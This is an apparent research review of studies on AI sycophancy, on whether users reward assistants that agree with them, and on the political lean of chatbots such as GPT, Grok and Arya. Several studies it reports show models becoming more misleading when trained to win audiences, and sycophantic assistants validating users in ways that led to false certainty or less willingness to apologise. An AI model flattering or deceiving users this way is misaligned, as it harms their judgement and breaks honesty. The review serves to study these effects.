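In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models that compete for an audience on someone else's behalf. They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personalities compared pairs of messages, and the models learned from the winning messages and the audience's comments. Another AI model then checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

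| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

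Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The election messages also became more populist. For example, one message first called its candidate a defender of the Constitution and later attacked the "radical progressive left".

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which make some of these changes sound larger than they are. For example, the 14% rise they report in deceptive marketing means that Llama went from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. The 189% rise in disinformation is for Qwen on the social media task, where Llama became more truthful and won more often. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, so the audience's preferences may not explain all of the dishonesty.

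Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. This suggests that what the model learned from simulated customers also worked on human ones, but it doesn't suggest that the false claims persuaded them.

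## Whether users want an assistant that agrees with them

Users' clicks and return visits reflect everything about a product, so to find out how much people like agreement itself, researchers give the same model different instructions about whether to take the user's side and compare how people rate each version. Two of the largest such experiments appear to contradict each other. People preferred an assistant that backed them up in one, but slightly preferred the less agreeable of two assistants in the other.

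### Support against criticism

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) first measured how often 11 leading models approve of what users have done or plan to do. The models approved 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and others vote on who was in the wrong. Voters had blamed the writer in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average. For general requests for advice, the researchers counted only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, which excluded about seven in ten of a typical model's answers. The models still approved more often than people when the researchers counted the excluded answers in other ways.

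They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed in a quarrel, and read a reply that either excused or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an assistant for eight rounds. Those whose assistant took their side rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and put their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

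The critical assistant was much harsher than a neutral one would be. Its instructions, which appear in an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), told it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". It did so whatever the user had done, so some people may have rated it lower for being wrong rather than for disagreeing. The imagined quarrels are better evidence that people like unwarranted support, because participants preferred the reply that excused the person even though outsiders had judged that person at fault.

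The supportive assistant approved of users about as often as leading commercial models do, so the live experiment shows that people prefer something like an ordinary assistant to one that condemns them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and explain that people often read neutral answers as approval.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference in politics. Across three experiments, 3,285 participants consistently preferred chatbots that validated their beliefs to chatbots that challenged them. They considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, although the researchers had told both which side to take. The chatbots' validation made the conversations more enjoyable, while their one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more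 certain. If a company knew whether its users were rewarding the validation or the one-sided facts, it could perhaps keep much of the enjoyment and leave out the slant.

### More support than usual

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared an ordinary assistant with a more sycophantic version. Each of their 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much tax someone owes, or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to an assistant for about three minutes. The ordinary version had instructions meant to make it resemble ChatGPT. The more sycophantic version had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

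The ordinary version was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% in the more sycophantic version. Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot in a later task, from an average of 65%, though this difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants had a reason to answer carefully, because the researchers acted on the choice for a random 1% of them.

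These effects are tiny. Half the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, and on each measure participants' preference for the newer model was roughly three times as large as the effect of sycophancy. But with 10,000 conversations, the experiment was big enough to rule out more than a negligible gain in repeat use, so a company that made its assistant this much more sycophantic would have slightly annoyed its customers for little or no increase in use.

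Participants may have been less tolerant of flattery in this setting than they would be at home. Most of the tasks paid them real money based on their decisions, so bad advice could cost them. People who describe a quarrel to a chatbot face no such immediate penalty. However, the tasks do resemble what people want assistants for. When participants could choose which decisions to discuss with an assistant, they more often picked complex ones and ones with a correct answer, and less often moral ones.

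### Where liking stops rising

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments compared different levels of agreement. In live conversations, Cheng and colleagues compared a roughly ordinary level with a lower one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a roughly ordinary level with a higher one. People could prefer an ordinary assistant to both a hostile one and a fawning one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level of validation that users like best.

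A simple formula shows how far the two experiments support this. Suppose that liking is highest at some level of agreement a\*, and falls by k(a − a\*)² as an assistant's level a moves away from it in either direction. If one assistant has level a₁ and another has a higher level a₂, the difference in liking in favour of the more agreeable one is

2k(a₂ − a₁)[a\* − (a₁ + a₂)/2]

Users prefer the more agreeable of two assistants only when the best level of agreement lies above the midpoint between them. Conlon and Schwardmann's result therefore puts the best level below about 70% supporting considerations, halfway between their assistants' 62% and 77%. Cheng and colleagues' live experiment puts it above the midpoint between an assistant that condemns users and one that approves of them as often as commercial models do. The remaining range is wide enough to include both ordinary assistants and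 noticeably less agreeable ones. An experiment could narrow it by testing an assistant only moderately less agreeable than usual.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. The "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, the ordinary version had no special instructions about agreement, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. They tested each version on published benchmarks, then had 200 people each discuss content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one version. The last two columns compare ratings on five-point scales with those of the ordinary version.

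| Version | Accepted the user's assumptions | Answers still correct after a user repeatedly argued for a wrong one | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 82% | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Ordinary | 50% | 60% | – | – |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 45% | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 9% | +0.03 | −0.12 |

Only the objective version's ratings differed from the ordinary version's by more than chance would explain. People also trusted the objective version less, by half a point. Liking rose steeply from the objective version to the ordinary one and then levelled off, so "plateau" describes the evidence better than "peak". With about 50 people per version, the study could not have detected a decline as small as the one Conlon and Schwardmann measured, so both studies' results are consistent with a slight decline beyond the ordinary level.

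If users' preference for agreement plateaus, a company gains little from extra flattery but could lose customers by making its assistant much less agreeable. Demand would then do more to keep assistants agreeable than to make them more agreeable.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 participants briefly discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without knowing which was which, and then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The "neutral" assistant was less agreeable than an ordinary one, because the researchers used a second model to remove affirming language from its answers.

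Set side by side, the experiments fall into a consistent pattern.

| Experiment | Topic | Less agreeable assistant | More agreeable assistant | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues (live) | Users' own quarrels | Condemned the user's actions | As approving as commercial models | More agreeable |
| Rathje and colleagues | Politics | Challenged the user's beliefs | Validated them | More agreeable |
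| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal situations | Neutral, with affirmation removed, or challenging | Agreed with and supported the user | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Public policy | Put accuracy first | Ordinary | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Public policy | Ordinary | Mildly or strongly sycophantic | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Mostly economic decisions | Ordinary | More sycophantic | Less agreeable, slightly |

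People preferred the more agreeable assistant whenever the alternative was less agreeable than usual, but not when the alternative was ordinary. This difference in the alternatives explains most of the apparent conflict, but perhaps not all of it, because the topics varied with the alternatives. None of the studies compared an ordinary assistant with a more agreeable one on users' own quarrels and worries, where people may want more support than they do with a tax calculation. The GPT-4o update is another reason for caution, because users returned more often to the new version, which flattered them more than the previous one, although OpenAI had also made other changes.

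Most of these experiments changed both how much the assistant agreed and how it expressed itself. Naveed and Fain say that they cannot tell whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or its manner. People may dislike flattery only when they notice it. Participants in a study by Sun and Wang often found an assistant more authentic when it subtly shifted its position toward theirs (University of Florida, *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*). Sun said that people can often recognise excessive flattery but have more trouble noticing when an assistant changes its opinion in a neutral tone. If so, a company that responded to complaints about gushing could produce an assistant that flattered less openly but agreed just as much. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are running an experiment that varies the tone and the factual content of sycophantic answers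 separately (LaMontagne, *AI Sycophancy*).

### Whether models are becoming more sycophantic

If customers kept rewarding more agreement, competition should have made models steadily more sycophantic. To look for this trend, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading consumer products in September 2026. Each of their 30 tasks had two messages, one for each leaning.

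Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary version in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024 (an estimated fall of 0.24 percentage points a year). Measures of flattery and explicit agreement showed no significant trend either.

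This is good evidence against the idea that competition is making models ever more flattering, at least in advice about economic decisions. It is weaker evidence of what most users experience, because each model counts equally however many people use it. The test also used only the model's first reply, with no memory of the user, and could not include versions that companies had already withdrawn. About 27% of the model's answers to particular messages contained no consideration that the researchers could count, and the researchers scored these answers as balanced.

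The flat trend has several possible explanations. Companies may have found the level of agreement customers like, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. Customers could be pulling models toward more agreement while developers push the other way, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-5 less validating than GPT-4o. Similar training methods across the industry might keep models at a similar level without anyone aiming for it. The trend shows that demand has not overwhelmed the other influences, but it does not show how strong demand is.

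### Preferences before and after learning the truth

People in these experiments usually rated an assistant without knowing whether its answers were right, so they might have liked agreement for its own sake or taken it as a sign of accuracy.

Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran designed an experiment to separate the two motives and registered it in May 2026 as *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*. They planned to have 800 Americans answer multiple-choice questions, see an AI's answer to 30 of them, and rate it from zero to five stars. Half would learn the correct answer before rating and half afterwards. Some questions would cover English and mathematics, and others common misperceptions about social and political groups.

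The design also varies agreement while keeping accuracy almost constant. When a participant is wrong, the AI repeats the mistake 45% of the time in one condition and 25% in the other, but it gives the correct answer at a similar rate in both (44% and 47%). The remaining answers are wrong in some other way, so researchers can compare wrong answers that match the participant's with wrong answers that don't. If participants still prefer the matching answer after learning that both are wrong, they probably like agreement for its own sake.

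The registration reports no results from the main experiment. It reports that the pilot found large differences, of at least 0.62 standard deviations, but not which kind of answer people preferred. They could have liked an assistant that confirmed their errors or resented it.

Until such results appear, the evidence on informed preferences is indirect and mixed. The participants who considered validating chatbots unbiased were mistaken, and might have liked them less had they known. That would fit Cheng and Reshidi's model, in which sycophancy arises even though nobody has a taste for agreement. But the people who chose the sycophantic assistant in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so learning that its advice was poor might not have changed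 their minds.

### What the preferences imply for welfare

If people still like agreement after learning the truth, it gives them something they value, much as entertainment does. It may still be bad overall because it can harm someone else, as when an assistant talks a user out of apologising after a quarrel. If people stop liking agreement once they learn the truth, ratings and return visits overstate the assistant's value even to the user, and a company that follows those measures profits from its customers' mistake.

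People can also keep preferring an assistant that agrees with them when it doesn't serve their interests. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people either to discuss personal matters with an assistant for three weeks or to a control group that used none. People given a sycophantic assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful than those given a neutral one, and felt better afterwards. They also felt increasingly understood by the assistant over time. But they ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, and the assistants did not differ in their effect on general emotional well-being. Rating each conversation or counting return visits would not have revealed this lower satisfaction.

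Estimates of harm, like estimates of liking, depend on what the sycophantic assistant is compared with. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other party in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did. Part of the drop in willingness to apologise that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore have arisen because the critical assistant they used for comparison made people more willing to apologise.

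An ordinary assistant seems to help with many decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann found that, compared with no assistant, it reduced errors on tasks with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations. It also narrowed the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth, although 82% of the 249 experts they surveyed had expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic version did not detectably narrow the gap. People slightly preferred the version that informed them more, so in this setting their momentary preference was consistent with their welfare.

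Even an assistant that hasn't been told to agree with users can help them less than other sources of information. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had people try to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. An unmodified chatbot affected them much as one instructed to confirm their guesses did. Random examples that fitted the true rule helped people more, because some contradicted what they expected.

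Conlon and Schwardmann think ordinary sycophancy does little damage because people expect it and discount it. In their data, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users, which fits this explanation. But Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show that discounting has limits. They simulated users who reasoned perfectly and talked to a sycophantic chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round, the user stated an opinion and the chatbot picked the claim that best supported it. Some users became at least 99% sure of something false. This happened less often when the chatbot was restricted to true facts or users were warned that it might be sycophantic, but it still happened with both measures in place. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the average effect of three-minute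 conversations, and such conversations could be helpful on average even if much longer ones leave a few people badly misled.

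## Whether assistants' political lean matches what their users want

Unlike sycophancy, a default political lean is the same for every user, so users on one side will like it less. A company that sells to the whole public and follows its customers' tastes should therefore avoid any lean that many of them notice and dislike. Yet most leading assistants lean left on American political questions in at least some tests, which counts against the demand explanation.

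How much it counts depends on what a lean costs. Suppose half of an assistant's users stand at −1 on a scale from left to right and half stand at 1. As in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of newspapers, their dislike grows with the square of their distance from the answers. If the answers stand at −x, average dislike is

½(1 − x)² + ½(1 + x)² = 1 + x²

Average dislike is lowest at the centre, but a lean of 0.2 raises it by only 4%, because users on the left gain nearly as much as users on the right lose. A lean of 0.8 raises it by 64%. Demand should therefore rule out a large lean but put little pressure on a small one. If 60% of users were on the left, the best position would be −0.2, so a company with no politics of its own would choose a slight left lean.

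### What Americans notice

In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford measured the slant of AI models by asking the public to judge their answers. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and transgender rights, to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans then compared the answers without knowing which model had written them, and made 180,126 judgements.

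On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. People's average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were indistinguishable from neutral. One answer that people judged left-leaning, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, argued for abolishing the death penalty and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence.

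The researchers then told the models to take a neutral stance. The answers became more ambivalent, and people saw less slant in them, rated them higher and were more willing to use the models. Republicans' interest in future use rose only modestly. A company could remove much of the perceived lean with a short instruction, but the survey results are only a small commercial reason to do so. Stated interest may also overstate how many people would actually switch.

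In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports a second round that covered the major models released by late summer 2025. People found every model except Gemini noticeably left-leaning, and they rated Grok furthest left, despite Musk's marketing. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers that people considered unslanted much higher in quality. Partisans rated answers slanted toward their own side more highly than other people did, but still below the unslanted ones.

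The participants' preference for neutral answers is less clear than it looks, because they judged both slant and quality, and someone who likes an answer may call it neutral for that reason. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people considered chatbots unbiased when the chatbots agreed with them. The test in which models were told to be neutral is better evidence, because the researchers decided which answers were supposed to be neutral.

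The participants were also looking for slant, unlike most users. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) surveyed people in Britain who had used chatbots for political information before the 2024 election. Of these, 62% considered the chatbots politically neutral, and the rest split evenly over which way they leaned. Many users never come across the lean. Only 8% of Americans say they use chatbots for election information, according to a Pew figure that Bot Mutiny cites.

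### Where the models stood in 2026

In March 2026 the Financial Times published Burn-Murdoch's analysis of chatbots' political lean, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. According to the news site Hvylya, each chatbot discussed 61 topics from a survey of American voters with simulated users, half of whom had political views modelled on those of real Americans. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged most of these users slightly to the left, and Grok nudged most to the right. All four drew hardliners on both sides toward the centre, even when the chatbots had information about the user's politics.

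In May the research group Forum AI reported on chatbots' answers to more than 3,100 questions about the news. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The Washington Post's test, which limited each answer to 30 words, followed in June.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models with 20 role-play stories, such as a dispute over unionising at work. Each story had four stages, which pressed the model increasingly hard to take a side. Three AI judges scored the values in the answers from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Seven models scored between 25 and 39, while Grok scored −8, too close to zero to count as a lean. But the judges also gave 15.5 to a control answer the researchers had written to be balanced, so about half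 of the apparent left lean could come from the judges.

The table compares these results with Convovo's October test, which forced two models to name a candidate.

| Test | GPT or ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with simulated users (March) | Centre-left | – | Centre-left | Centre-right |
| News questions (May) | Left, when biased | Left, when biased | Left, when biased | Mostly right, when biased |
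| 30-word answers giving only left-leaning arguments (June) | 80% | 43% | 7% | 40% |
| Role-play (positive scores are left) | 29 | 25 | 28 | −8 |
| Forced choice of candidate (October) | Democrat, 97% | – | – | Republican, 92% |

GPT leaned left in every test, but Gemini's lean nearly disappeared in the Post's test, and Grok's changed direction. Model versions differ from row to row, which may explain some of this, but the form of the question probably explains more.

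### Why forced choices look more partisan than open answers

Convovo asked AI models about 479 races, three times each, with web search on. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT named the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok named the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. People who ask about a race usually live in the district, so a model that catered to its likely audience would have named the candidate from the district's dominant party.

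OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested a developer interface with a prompt "explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation", and that ChatGPT declines such requests. The objection is fair when it comes to most customers' experience. But Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, said that simple prompts later produced recommendations in the consumer apps too, and that these largely matched the earlier results.

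A forced choice also makes a small preference look like a large one. If a model rates the Democrat slightly ahead in every race, it will name the Democrat every time. The 97% figure shows that GPT nearly always prefers the same side, but it doesn't measure how strong that preference is. The role-play test measured position and commitment separately. On a five-point scale, the models' commitment to a position rose from 3.1 on a direct question to an average of 4.5 under pressure, while their average political position moved by less than one point in 200 between the first stage and the last.

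*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* replicated the Post's test and found that removing pressure has the opposite effect. It relaxed the Post's conditions one at a time and counted the answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
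| No instructions, and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excludes questions such as whether the United States should conquer new territory, where most Republicans would share the "left-only" answer.

An answer can cover both sides and still favour one. When AI judges rescored GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions, they found at least some preference for the left in 73% of them, although only 21% failed to give right-leaning arguments real consideration. They rated 11% as solidly left. They found some leftward preference in 30% of Claude's answers. These figures are rough, since Hall found that AI models' judgements of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

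No single test fully captures a model's political lean. Sakhawat (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that a model's position on political questionnaires did not significantly predict its errors when it classified texts by their political bias. Open answers matter most for demand because customers see them most often. GPT's lean in these answers seems to be frequent but mild, and a mild lean loses a company little business.

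### Where in training the lean arises

Arya, an assistant from the right-wing social network Gab, is the best evidence that the lean comes from pretraining text rather than from demand or the developer's wishes. Gab says it built the model with "conservative principles", and both the company and Arya's customers presumably want right-leaning answers. In the Post's test, however, half of Arya's answers gave only left-leaning arguments, as The Decoder reports, and it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

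*Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the lean to training text, which it describes as full of democratic, rights-focused discussion. But the models it compared were generally more liberal after fine-tuning than before, so pretraining cannot be the whole cause. In the role-play test, the basic version of Alibaba's Qwen scored 25.7 and the version fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 26.1, which suggests that fine-tuning added almost nothing to this model's lean. Part of the lean probably arises in pretraining, and how much a developer then adds varies from model to model.

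Convovo's follow-up shows that the lean can also arise after training. Parikh switched off web search for 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT chose the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined to choose in the other five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. 林 reports that across all 479 races, Grok refused on all three attempts in 441 and GPT did so in 43.

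Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", the numbers a model learns in training. The test rules out search results as the main cause of GPT's lean, but it cannot separate pretraining from fine-tuning because the weights reflect every stage of training. Grok's preference for Republicans depended on search. Posts on X appeared in the search results behind 41% of its answers, and a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in those behind 39%. Each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens (words or parts of words) that Convovo had not written and could not read. These may be instructions from xAI, which would make Grok's lean a supply-side choice or part of how xAI positions Grok in the market.

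Much of the human feedback used to train assistants comes from paid workers rather than customers, so that part is not a demand-side cause. *Value Drifts* found that example answers, which developers write or select, shape a model's values far more than feedback does. Developers' staff may add a lean without meaning to. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* argues that people who work at AI companies around San Francisco are more liberal than the country as a whole and may read a left-leaning answer as apolitical.

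A company that disliked its model's lean could change it. In 2024 David Rozado showed that modest computing power and a little tailored training data could move a model to a chosen political position, according to Mind Matters (2024). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all say they want balanced answers, and federal buyers now require neutrality, so few companies can see a left lean as a selling point. Hall told Schaul he was surprised that Gemini's rivals had not caught up with it. The most likely reason is that the remaining lean loses them too few customers to make fixing it urgent.

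### Whether customers reward something that brings the lean with it

Customers could cause a left lean without wanting one, much as Meta's chatbot came to repeat farewells because users rewarded friendly ones. They might do so by rewarding truthfulness, the quality that PRISM participants most often asked for. A 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues, recounted in the LessWrong replication, found that reward models trained only to favour true statements tended to acquire a modest left lean. If raters reward truthfulness, part of the lean is a by-product of demand, although developers have their own reasons to want true answers.

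This explanation works better for climate change or vaccines, where one party's position is closer to the scientific consensus, than for the death penalty. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly chose topics involving competing values that facts alone cannot settle, and people saw a left slant on those too. A habit that a model learns on factual questions might spread to moral ones, but Fulay and colleagues' result does not show that this happens.

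Customers' dislike of bigotry is another possible explanation for the lean. The replication argues that a racist answer costs a company far more business than an excessively progressive one, so developers train hardest against racism. Open bigotry often appears alongside ordinary conservative opinions in internet text, so a model trained to avoid bigotry may also become less likely to express those opinions. Business buyers may add to the pressure, since they would lose the most from an offensive answer. The argument is plausible but untested. One test would be to vary the amount of anti-bigotry training and measure the model's politics.

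### Whether the lean suits the people who use it

A lean that looks like a mistake in the United States may suit a company's customers as a whole. ChatGPT has several times as many weekly users as the United States has people, so most of them live elsewhere. In many of their countries, even conservatives support public healthcare, which American tests count as a left-wing cause. The Chalmers result, in which most models were near the middle of Swedish politics, fits this explanation, though shared training text would explain it equally well. Gemini also has a worldwide audience, but it gave both sides in 93% of its answers to the Post.

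The mix of users within the United States is a weaker explanation. Burn-Murdoch matched simulated users to chatbots using polling on which assistants each party's supporters prefer. The direction of each chatbot's nudge stayed the same, so the measured lean is not an artifact of who uses which assistant. The analysis doesn't show whether any company adjusted its model to suit its users.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave models the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people from −10 (left) to 10 (right) on economic questions. In English, three generations of OpenAI models scored almost the same, with GPT-3.5 at −5.65, GPT-4o at −5.68 and GPT-5.2 at −5.71. These scores show no sign that customers pushed OpenAI toward the American centre. However, the questionnaire makes a model agree or disagree, so it could miss a growing tendency to give both sides in open answers.

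In French, GPT-3.5's score moved right to −0.87, while GPT-5.2's moved left to −7.43. French speakers' preferences are unlikely to explain why two models from the same company moved in opposite directions. The wording of the questionnaire is not the main reason either, because new translations produced similar shifts. Some individual results changed with the translation, so any figure for a model's lean applies only to the language and questionnaire that produced it.

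An assistant's political lean does not always change with language. Weeber and colleagues (2026), cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, found few differences among five European languages. When they trained models on political preferences in English alone, the answers shifted by almost the same amount in all five. If commercial training works the same way, the people who rate English answers help set an assistant's politics for customers who never use it in English.

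## Assistants sold to political groups, and customers who switch over a company's values

Cable television came to serve a divided audience with separate channels, a strategy economists call segmentation. The market for assistants will divide the same way only if sellers offer assistants that answer political questions differently and people choose between them partly for that reason.

### Assistants with a political promise

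Musk sells Grok as a "non-woke" assistant. Gab says it built Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles", according to The Decoder. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, offers an AI search tool called Truth Search.

In 2025, Brookings gave two political quizzes to these three assistants and four mainstream ones. One quiz, the Political Compass, has an economic scale and a social scale. The other, from Pew, sorts people into groups that range from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

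| Assistant | Political Compass | Pew quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Clearly further right than in earlier tests | "Establishment liberal" |
| Arya | The most conservative of the seven on both scales | "Faith and flag conservative" |
| Truth Search | On the liberal side of both scales | "Outsider left" |

Only Arya consistently gave the kind of answers its seller had promised. Asked in the quiz to rate each party out of 100, it gave the Republicans 70 and the Democrats 20, while nearly all the other assistants gave both parties 50 or declined to answer. But Arya was unreliable in other ways. Brookings asked every question three times, and Arya's answer varied on 42.5% of them. It also jumbled the options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "strongly agree".

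The Washington Post's later test seems to contradict this, since half of Arya's answers there gave only left-leaning arguments. But the Post asked Arya for a short written argument, while the quizzes asked it to choose from a list. Gab may have trained Arya to pick conservative options without much changing what it writes in its own words, or Gab may have changed the model between the two tests. If the first explanation is right, a small company can teach a model conservative positions more easily than conservative arguments, and customers mostly see the arguments.

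Truth Search runs on Perplexity, another company's AI search engine, and Brookings found little sign that Truth Social had changed anything except the sources. The tool cited the same few conservative outlets for every question, and the articles often had little to do with the subject. A question about public broadcasting produced one relevant article and others on topics such as Trump's appearance at the United Nations and the Chinese Communist Party. The answers were still left of centre. Choosing the links is much cheaper than retraining a model, and it makes the product look conservative to anyone who checks the sources.

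Reliable counts of Arya's and Truth Search's users are hard to find. The Pew Research Center's February survey asked about seven brands, but not these two. It found that 3% of adults had used Character.ai, the least used of the seven.

Estimates of Grok's market share vary widely. Click Vision's *Grok AI Usage Statistics* repeats an estimate from the analytics firm Apptopia that Grok had 17.8% of the US chatbot market in early 2026, up from 1.9% in January 2025. In the Ipsos survey a few weeks later, only 5% of adults had used Grok in the past week, and Grok made up about 6% of all the uses people named. Sensor Tower's estimate of under 5% of assistant apps is much closer to the survey. Grok may well have grown quickly in 2025, but its share is probably far below 17.8%.

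Other sellers want the same customers. Townhall Media, a conservative publisher, advertises a product called Patriot AI in the menu of its news site RedState. *So It Begins* (Becker, 2026), published on RedState in December, said that OpenAI had briefly banned the conservative outlet Real America's Voice over alleged election interference. Townhall Media has a commercial interest in publicizing such grievances because it has its own assistant to sell.

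Some people in the target audience object to the idea. *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*, a commentary by Dennis Petri in Christian Daily International, argues that people need tools that help them find out when they are wrong. Left-leaning customers have less reason to look for a special product, because most leading assistants already lean left.

### Whether Grok follows its customers or Musk

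Grok is harder to explain than Arya because Musk's opinions usually match the tastes of the customers he advertises to. The best evidence that Grok reflects Musk's opinions is the timing of the changes to it.

In February 2025 an xAI employee's instruction briefly shielded Musk and Trump from criticism. In July the company changed Grok's system prompt to tell it to assume that some information from the media was biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That month Musk also promised to fix an "idiotic" answer by the next morning. The New York Times asked the May and July versions of Grok the same political questions. Brookings reports that the answers to more than half of the questions moved right, especially those about government and the economy.

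Musk had publicly criticised Grok's answers before the July changes. A company responding to customer demand would more likely have changed the model after weeks of ratings or usage data.

Musk's customers also had complaints. *Sam Altman Points Out That Elon Musk's "Anti-Woke" Grok AI Seems to Support Kamala Harris* (Tangermann) describes how Altman asked Grok who would make the better president, and Grok chose Harris. In November 2025 the conservative site PJ Media (2025) showed Grok a ballot with California's Proposition 50, a Democratic plan to redraw the state's congressional districts, and Grok recommended voting yes. Answers like these undercut xAI's promise that Grok would be different from ChatGPT, so the company had a commercial reason to move Grok to the right even if Musk had not cared.

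By October 2026 Grok was choosing Republicans in 92% of the forced choices in Convovo's test, and it named the same candidate as GPT in fewer than a tenth of the races, according to Bot Mutiny. Both explanations predict this result. But Musk had been promoting Grok as "anti-woke" long before PJ Media's complaint. If many customers had been leaving over its left-leaning answers, xAI would probably have fixed them sooner, unless the fix was technically difficult, as Arya's record suggests it might have been.

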